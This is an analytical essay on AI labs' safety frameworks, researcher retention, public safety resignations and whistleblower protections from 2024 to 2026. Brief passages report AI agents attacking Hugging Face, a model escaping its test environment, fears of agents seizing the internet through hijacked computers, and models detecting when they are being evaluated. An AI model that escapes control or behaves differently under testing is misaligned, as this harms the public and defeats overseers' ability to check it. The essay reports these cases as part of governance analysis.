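Even outsiders don't seem to give companies much credit just for having a framework. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) summarises how the AI safety community generally ranks companies on safety effort. Anthropic comes first, followed by DeepMind, OpenAI and the start-up Thinking Machines together. Meta and xAI had both published frameworks almost a year earlier, but they are in the group below, with the French company Mistral. This is one author's impression of a community's opinion, but it suggests that companies get little credit for publishing late to meet a government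 deadline.

A safety researcher may also join a company she distrusts because she thinks her work will do the most good there. Her choice rewards the company for having dangerous models to work on.

### OpenAI's offer of computing power

OpenAI's most explicit attempt to use its commitment to safety to recruit was its promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) spread the 20% over four years, and its opening paragraph followed the offer with an invitation for excellent researchers and engineers to join. Alignment researchers test ideas by training and running large models, and few employers own enough chips for that.

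*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team never got anything close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and teams could ask for more in between, but management routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 led to the team losing Sutskever, its only member with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. One said the problem had been there from the start.

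The promise was also too vague for anyone to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get equal amounts each year, or whether it would get 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth.

In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked OpenAI how it was honouring the pledge and, if it wasn't, what share of its computing power went to safety. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the pledge, and in a post quoted by NDTV, Altman applied the 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company". The 2023 announcement partly supports him, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it reserved the computing power for the long-term problem Superalignment was working on, and described work on the safety of current products as additional.

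If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI did not keep its promise to the team it had recruited. The company has until July 2027 to meet the pledge, which covers a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, probably a small amount compared with what it has now. OpenAI may well meet the letter of the pledge without anyone outside being able to check.

The episode is good evidence that OpenAI expected safety resources to attract researchers. It also shows that a company can lose researchers by disappointing them, since one of the team's two leaders was soon doing the same research for a competitor.

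### What a framework might be worth: an invented example

Suppose a company employs 100 alignment researchers and loses 20 of them a year. It publishes a framework, and yearly departures fall to 12. If each replacement costs $3 million, the company saves 8 × $3 million, or $24 million a year.

The framework may also force the company to delay a model, at a cost of $1 billion. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the expected cost is $10 million and the framework leaves the company $14 million better off. At 5%, the expected cost is $50 million and the company is $26 million worse off. The company breaks even at 2.4%. All these numbers are made up and leave out the cost of the testing.

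The chance of a delay is low while models are far below the framework's thresholds and rises as they approach them. A company that weighs this chance against easier recruitment would therefore lose interest in its promise at about the time the promise began to protect anyone. If the company can rewrite the framework, it can recruit more easily in the early years and later remove the clause that could require a delay.

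Researchers could threaten to leave if the company dropped the clause, but many of them would have to mean it. At a 5% chance of delay, dropping the clause saves $50 million a year, enough to replace almost 17 people. Yearly departures would have to rise from 12 to 29 before the change lost the company money, and only 20 people a year left when it had no framework at all.

A framework is worth more to a company when researchers are more expensive to replace. At $10 million per replacement, the company would save $80 million a year and break even at an 8% chance of delay. On this reasoning, the bidding for researchers in 2025 and 2026 should have pushed companies towards stricter promises, but Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February 2026. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *最安全的AI公司，也守不住安全承诺* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the boundaries had proved vaguer than expected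 and a rigid pause unworkable. That may be true, and the incentive in the example would have pushed in the same direction.

A researcher comparing employers should ask who can change a framework, and what they would lose by changing it, before giving much weight to its commitments.

### Pay, computing power and colleagues

The rival explanation is that researchers choose employers for money, chips and talented colleagues, and that safety matters little. This looks mostly right for AI researchers in general. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan why people were leaving, and they didn't mention safety. They cited cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the race, low morale, and the appeal of pre-IPO stock in OpenAI and Anthropic. Some researchers also disliked DeepMind's turn from open-ended science to products.

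Money doesn't explain every researcher's move. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026 without giving a public reason. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, Kahn (2026) doubted that pay was the motive and guessed that Jumper saw a better scientific opportunity.

Meta's recruiting drive in the summer of 2025 was a partial test. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often approached researchers at rival companies himself. OODA Loop reported that Amodei, at Anthropic, refused to match the offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't targeted, and that he said his employees were staying anyway. They may have stayed out of loyalty to Anthropic's mission, but the company's shares were also rising quickly, so staying may have paid very well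 too.

For alignment researchers, the two explanations are harder to separate. Superalignment's members wanted chips for safety research, so a refusal of computing power was also evidence of the company's priorities. Colleagues also make the explanations hard to separate. Once a company has hired many of the best-known people in a small field, others will come to work with them, and they may keep coming after the policy that attracted the first ones has changed. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, more than to any other company, although Anthropic had loosened its framework about halfway through that year. The prospect of a stock market listing could also have attracted them.

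It is harder to establish whether rivals copied Anthropic's framework to protect their recruitment, because governments were pressing for such policies at the same time and companies seldom announce that they fear losing staff. An internal memo from 2023 giving retention as a reason would be far better evidence than the dates when the frameworks were published. When the bidding for researchers became fierce, the visible response was financial. Google, for instance, gave some DeepMind researchers stock options that became theirs sooner than usual.

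### Does equity weaken the threat to leave?

Equity (shares or options to buy them) usually vests in stages, and an employee who leaves early forfeits whatever hasn't vested. Managers know that this makes a threat to resign more expensive to carry out.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios, in an interview that Huxiu relays, that without vested equity he no longer had a reason to push up Anthropic's valuation. Giving up so much money made him easier to believe. Yet he still considered Anthropic by far the most responsible company in the field. Since he thought even Anthropic was unsafe, he had no better AI company to move to, so his departure gives competitors little reason to improve their frameworks.

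Once shares have vested, they can make leaving easier rather than harder. A researcher who is already rich can afford to quit, especially if her company is publicly listed and she can sell her shares when she likes. At a private company, she may have to wait for a sale that the company arranges. Until 2024, former OpenAI employees also risked losing even vested equity under the company's exit paperwork if they criticised it.

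Equity also affects what employees argue for while they stay. If a delay costs the company $1 billion, part of the loss falls on employees who own shares, including the safety researcher who recommends the delay. This may influence her without her realizing it, because people are poor judges of their own motives. Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, so they won't gain personally from those shares, but a cause they support will still lose money if the price falls. However, colleagues may listen more readily to someone inside the company who would lose as much as they would.

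Unvested shares also influence where people go when they leave. A rich competitor can compensate a recruit for the shares she forfeits, while a university or a nonprofit such as METR generally can't. A researcher who is unhappy about safety at one AI company therefore has a strong financial reason to move to another.

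## Do public resignations change what companies commit to?

An employee who resigns and publicly explains why can embarrass a company that presents itself as careful, and gives journalists and politicians a witness.

Staff resigned publicly over safety in two waves. The first was at OpenAI from April 2024 to January 2025, and the second, which began in February 2026, included staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had published frameworks before any of these people left, so the resignations can't explain why the frameworks exist, but they can help show whether staff pressure made them stricter.

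### OpenAI loses its safety leaders

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. Sutskever announced his resignation on 14 May, and Leike followed within hours. Sutskever's friendly farewell made no requests and said he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

Leike explained his resignation on 17 May, saying that safety at OpenAI had come second to new products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He wanted the company to spend far more of its effort preparing for its next generations of models. OpenAI dissolved his Superalignment team the same week.

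Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for what would follow. He described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish.

More people left that autumn. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported the exit of Miles Brundage on 23 October. Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. OpenAI disbanded his team too. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, left soon afterwards. She cited changes in the company's culture and in her ability to do safety work there, according to TweakTown's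 *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. In January 2025 Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced that he had left two months earlier and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Altman replied the same day that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. On 28 May OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four members, so he was helping to oversee his own work. In September OpenAI turned it into a committee of directors without him, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee gained the power to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware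 made the committee's oversight part of their terms.

The committee can hold back a product, which is a real change. But Leike had asked for effort and computing power, and OpenAI's safety work continued to lose senior people. The committee was supposed to consult five experts from inside the company. OpenAI moved one of them, Madry, from Preparedness to other research in July. Two others left, Schulman in August and Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, in November.

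OpenAI barely changed the thresholds in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which it published in April 2025, after nearly everyone in this wave had left. The High threshold for biology stayed much the same. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which Astra met in September 2026, was already in the December 2023 version in almost the same words. So when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, it was applying a threshold that predated all of these resignations.

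Other changes in the 2025 text tightened the framework in some places and loosened it in others. OpenAI added written reports on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. It also dropped persuasion from its list of dangers and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. None of the people who left seems to have asked publicly for stricter thresholds, which may partly explain why OpenAI didn't offer any. They wanted resources, honesty and different priorities, which a framework's table of thresholds doesn't cover.

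### February 2026

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, resigned, warning that the world was in peril. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reports that he was leaving partly to write poetry. His letter focused more on his own values than on what Anthropic should do. In the same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, and Hieu Pham, a colleague who stayed, wrote that he finally felt the existential threat from AI.

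Tech Brew (2026) treated these exits and several at xAI as signs of a wider ethical problem. The xAI exits are poor examples of this, because two of the company's founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, posted amicable goodbyes, and Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Counting them makes the February wave look bigger than it was.

That week OpenAI also disbanded its 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor. OpenAI gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist, and by August he had left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists him with three other safety or ethics leaders who left that summer: Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar.

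Before the end of February, Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with its current, narrower one. Sharma's departure didn't prevent the change, and it surely didn't cause it, since Karnofsky had been working on the policy for a year. Few people outside the industry were following the subject, and Axios noted that it got hardly any attention in the White House or Congress.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

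On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He had done the same kind of research at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were caught in a race to get there first, on the theory that no competitor would be as careful. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that most earlier rebukes of this sort had been aimed at OpenAI.

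Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and he did not say that it had broken its RSP. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to skip steps in its oversight. He thought fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing on. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which is a problem for any policy that relies on tests.

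The Anthropic worker who quit made some loose suggestions, although Forlini (2026) complained that he had not said what anyone should do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he urged other researchers to use the moment to call for different conditions. According to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, he thought that agreements between the leading American companies on the pace of development were becoming more realistic, and that an extreme situation might require a temporary halt.

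Two colleagues who kept their jobs then backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he said that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI systems, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that more senior employees tended to worry more, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and distrust of competitors.

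Hubinger's number was not unusual for the field. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something equally severe from losing control of AI. But senior staff had not previously said this about their own employer while still working there. Their statement was harder to dismiss as a former employee's bitterness or as marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing, because it came from both a man who had given up his unvested shares and two managers who still worked for the company, and because it included an admission that Anthropic had no plan.

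### Why so many people read it

Coxon's announcement had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. That was 28 times as many as Leike's. Sharma got about one million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. MPR News (2026) counted views as people when it reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but one person can account for several views.

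Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was any better than the earlier ones. By September Americans were angry about data centres and electricity bills, and surveys found at least 71% opposed to having a data centre nearby. Public opinion had only begun to turn in February, when Sharma left. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which people believe a claim more because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't tell from the number of views whether Coxon was right.

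The resignation did affect who responded. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill. Earlier resignations had mostly embarrassed companies within their own industry. This one gave politicians from both American parties a reason to ask about the companies' promises, a kind of pressure that a single employee can rarely create.

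### Amodei's essay

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that Anthropic had issued no corporate response, but its chief executive, Amodei, responded soon afterwards. paddo quotes him as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and concludes that their dispute was over whether to keep building, not over the facts.

On 12 September Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing AI down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, presented a full French translation the same day and asked whether Amodei was changing his doctrine. To some extent he was. Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares such research to studying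 human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time for alignment.

Amodei gives two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

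His plan has three parts:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access of the kind an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

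Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and left the rest to negotiation. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had begun work, and he proposed legislation that would require them. Anthropic also delayed training its next model.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted much of the diagnosis but objected to who was making it. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf did not think the industry should police itself. A general slowdown may hurt the leading company less than its competitors, which gives Amodei a commercial motive for the coordinated parts of his plan, but little for letting outsiders watch his staff at work.

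### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about three weeks later. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October that the company's culture was broken, and he repeated the criticism to NPR (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

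Robinson criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted the rigour of a nuclear power plant, where operators can't learn from a meltdown and try again. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The company was already pausing some training when his essay appeared.

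Robinson's complaint gives reason to doubt that better frameworks will solve the problem. He knew the framework from the inside through the launch reports, where OpenAI published its test results, and he did not think a missing rule was to blame. Under a stricter threshold, the same hurried people would still have to decide whether a model had crossed it. He also mentioned that three and a half years had made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, so few people there can remember what the company promised in 2023.

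### How the departures line up with company decisions

| Departure | What the person wanted | What the company did | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | More effort and computing power for safety | Dissolved Superalignment; formed a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May and removed Altman from it in September | Uproar over exit agreements; aftermath of the 2023 board crisis |
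| Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Better preparation for AGI; freedom to publish | Disbanded AGI Readiness; revised the framework in April 2025 with thresholds much as before | Competition; reorganisation |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 9 February 2026 | No specific policy | Narrowed its pause commitment later that month | A rewrite already in progress |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 8 September 2026 | Agreements between companies on pace | Amodei's essay of 12 September; embedded evaluators | Hugging Face attack; faster progress; the July 2026 staff letter; share sale |
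| Robinson, OpenAI, early October 2026 | Nuclear-plant rigour | Said it was strengthening its practices | A pause in training had already begun |

No company in the table made a threshold stricter. The two actions that might count as successes for staff are OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's evaluators, and both concern who checks a company's decisions.

The timing suggests that Leike's resignation influenced OpenAI's committee, which came eleven days after his posts. Altman had also just conceded that Leike was right, which gives the link some support, although OpenAI's announcement of the committee didn't mention him. But the committee was a poor match for Leike's complaints. Comparison with Google DeepMind also weakens the case that resignations produce policy. DeepMind published its full Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation, and no wave of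 safety resignations had forced it to. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, had left Google a year before to speak freely about the risks, but he said that the company had acted responsibly. Still, the resignations at OpenAI probably brought the committee forward, and may be the reason it exists.

In the case of the evaluators, the four days between Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay are weaker evidence of Coxon's influence than they seem. The essay takes about half an hour to read and sets out a plan that extends to China, so Amodei had probably been working on it before Coxon resigned. He says he had become convinced over several months. Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared and how many people read it.

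The demand closest to Amodei's promise of outside evaluators came from Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR and was among those who called Coxon's account broadly accurate. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) asked for independent assessments, stricter incident reporting and frameworks that meet minimum standards. He published this on 11 September, the day before Amodei promised to let in outside evaluators and named METR as an example. One day is too short for the post to have caused the promise. But Benton had worked at the company until two weeks earlier, and he may well have argued for the same things there, though no public record shows whether he did.

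Amodei agreed with Coxon but gave his own reasons for the plan, and statements from leaders at other companies support his account. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned the day before Coxon resigned that the world was unprepared, and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Karpf records that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Leaders at several companies were moving in the same direction at once, and the summer's incidents explain that better than a resignation at one company does.

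### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio shared a Turing Award for helping to develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. On 8 October he published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

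Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved, and he suspects others of something similar. He quotes *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), in which Coxon describes colleagues who have accepted the race as inevitable and concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. Bengio's letter also asks people to join efforts like his own. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in how people answer, though he can also offer some of them jobs.

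The usual argument against resigning is that someone less conscientious will take the job. Benton reports that many safety researchers feel trapped between that outcome and staying, which risks taking part in enormous harm. Hubinger and Marks are the best recent examples of what staying allows. When they confirmed Coxon's account, they had current knowledge of the company, and they could keep working with their teams afterward.

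OpenAI's history supports the worry that resignations remove safety advocates from a company, and in one respect the outcome was worse than that argument predicts. After Leike and Brundage resigned, OpenAI abolished their teams, so the remaining members lost their organised voice. But the teams may already have lost influence. Superalignment was failing to get the computing power it had been promised months before its leaders quit, and their departure may have resulted from the team's decline as much as it contributed to it.

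The scarcity of safety researchers supports both sides of the dispute. It strengthens a researcher's threat to leave, but it also means a bigger gap in the safeguards if she goes.

The kind of work a leaver did matters more. Coxon did pretraining, which makes models more capable, so his exit removed nobody from the safety team and the objection that leavers abandon the safeguards barely applies to him. It applies strongly to someone who tests models for biological-weapons risks. Bengio's advice to safety-minded staff covers both of them. I would weigh it differently for each, but a company loses little if only one person leaves, whichever job they did.

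The record's largest weakness as a test of Bengio's proposal is that every resignation in the table involved only one person or a handful of people. The OpenAI staff letter that preceded Altman's return in November 2023 showed what a mass threat can do, but its signers were defending their chief executive and had job offers from Microsoft, so they risked little by making it. Safety-minded staff have never tried anything on that scale. They face a coordination problem, since anyone who leaves alone gives up pay and influence for little effect. That may be why some people who leave now address their colleagues as well as their managers, as Coxon did in his posts and Shaya Zarkesh did in a letter to former colleagues.

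Where people go also affects how much their departure achieves. Amodei claims that even a few recruits can change a competitor's behaviour. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, and he names no company or practice. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because the competitor learns what it would have to change to win the next candidate, which it wouldn't learn from a researcher who left the industry in despair.

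There is little evidence that resigning in protest tightens a framework, and not much more that staying quiet and hoping for influence does, though private arguments leave little evidence either way. Among the visible cases, the most promising are those in which people left for work that gave them some leverage over their old employer. Barnes left OpenAI, taking dangerous-capability testing with her, and built METR around it. Benton has now joined her there, and if METR sends evaluators into Anthropic, he could help check the company's promises without depending on it for his pay.

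## What keeps staff from speaking, and what protection have they won?

Most of the people who resigned publicly described their employer's priorities and culture but gave few details of test results or security failures. Contracts and gaps in the law partly explain why they held back, and staff have campaigned against both since 2024.

### Four restraints

A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from revealing what she learned at work. Technology companies routinely use them, with good reason, because a rival would pay a lot for the details of a training run. But nearly all the evidence a safety researcher could offer is also confidential, such as a model's score on a weapons test or an unfixed security flaw. She can take that evidence to her managers, but her concerns may be about them.

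A non-disparagement agreement restricts more than a confidentiality agreement because it also covers opinions. Someone bound only by confidentiality can call a company reckless as long as she keeps its secrets, but if she has also promised not to disparage it, she can't, even when the facts are well known.

Companies can back up these contracts by threatening an employee's equity. The harshest threat is to her vested shares, because she has already earned them as pay, and at a private company the threat can last until she is able to sell them.

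Staff may also lack legal protection when they warn about AI dangers, many of which break no law. The United States has no general whistleblower statute (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Private employees mostly depend on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, or on state laws, most of which protect only reports of illegal acts. California's general law has this limit, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test and reach Hugging Face's systems, and who warned a government body beforehand. They think it is unclear whether any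 law would have protected her.

### OpenAI's exit papers

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation, Vox reported that the papers OpenAI gave to departing employees included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. William Saunders, who had left the Superalignment team that February, later told senators that people who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and that those who signed could not tell anybody they had done so, San Francisco Public Press reported. A letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024) describes the same penalty for former employees who criticised OpenAI.

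The secrecy clause kept people who had signed from explaining their silence, so outsiders could easily assume they had no complaints. The terms became public partly because Kokotajlo had refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk.

Altman responded the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature on them. On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI sent former employees a memo releasing them from the agreements. It later told senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees.

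In July a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards Congress created for people who report securities violations. Securities law is one of the few areas of American law that protect private-sector employees who speak up, so the whistleblowers could argue that the contracts were illegal without having to prove anything about the dangers of AI.

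### The Right to Warn letter

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

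The signatories listed a wide range of risks. They began with the entrenchment of existing inequalities, went on to manipulation and misinformation, and ended with a loss of control over AI systems that could result in human extinction. Their demands would have helped an employee worried about any of these. They asked AI companies:

- not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
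- to set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The demand about confidential information was the boldest, but the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should try it first.

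Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticized letters like this one for containing little about what safe development would look like in practice. The only specific complaint it found from Kokotajlo in the New York Times story accompanying the letter was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later reversed itself, according to Senator Warren's office, which describes a test of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model.

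Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might have stopped them from saying more. OpenAI had lifted the non-disparagement terms 12 days earlier, so those terms explain little of what the signatories left out. But confidentiality terms still applied, and they cover the details readers found missing.

### What the companies conceded

The letter came too late to explain OpenAI's biggest concession. Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage are much more likely causes. The letter may have helped to spread the change to other companies, though the scandal at OpenAI could have done so without it. In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and said it was removing them. In October Anthropic added its promise about non-disparagement to the RSP. The current version still lets Anthropic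 use non-disparagement clauses, but they must leave employees free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists, and OpenAI's old agreements allowed neither.

OpenAI told senators that it had opened a version of the anonymous channel, called the "Integrity Line," in March 2024, before either the exit papers or the letter became public. Warren asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who used it. OpenAI also pointed to an employee handbook that banned retaliation and allowed reports to government agencies. Warren asked which would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract.

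Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of the RSP, anonymously if they like, to either the Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who doesn't report to that officer. A complaint about the officer also goes to a board member. The board gets quarterly updates that include reports the company could not substantiate. The channel looks well designed for catching breaches, but an employee who thinks Anthropic is following its policy, and that the policy is too weak, has no breach to report. The channel also stays inside the company, whereas the signatories had wanted one that reached regulators and independent experts.

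Support for open criticism is harder to verify, and the evidence is mixed. Hubinger and Marks criticised the industry under their own names in September 2026 while working at Anthropic, a risk that no current OpenAI employee had taken in the 2024 letter. But in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove a firing like this was retaliation, and that it discourages her former colleagues from speaking up anyway.

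Neither company seems to have agreed to let staff publish confidential information. Anthropic's policy includes no such promise, and the OpenAI handbook terms quoted in Warren's letter cover only disclosures to government agencies. Agreeing would let each employee decide when to reveal the company's secrets, so this was the least likely of the demands to succeed.

### Saunders testifies

Three months after signing the letter, Saunders gave a Senate subcommittee details that the letter had lacked. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he described long periods when weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests of whether models can help with biological weapons, but thought it had repeatedly put release ahead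 of rigour. He asked Congress for a clear point of contact, legal protection for whistleblowers, and outside testing before and after release.

Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from its AI ethics team, testified at the same hearing. She described whistleblowing as standing alone against a rich company whose lawyers are waiting for the smallest mistake. Saunders told the senators that the witnesses might have different worries about AI but could find common ground. People concerned about bias and people concerned about extinction could both support a right to speak. The law California passed a year later treated the two groups differently.

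### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It protects staff in two ways, with different rules about who qualifies.

California already protected any employee who reports a violation of the law, and SB 53 expands what counts as a violation. Large developers must now publish a catastrophic-risk framework and follow it, so their employees are protected if they tell the state attorney general that the company has broken its own framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, calls this the law's major success. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet the definition of a large developer, which requires more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.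 Other companies probably meet it now.

SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only from "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks a court could read this to include everyone in information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

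- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

In LawAI's reading, a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would a cyberattack of any size that a person directs a model to carry out.

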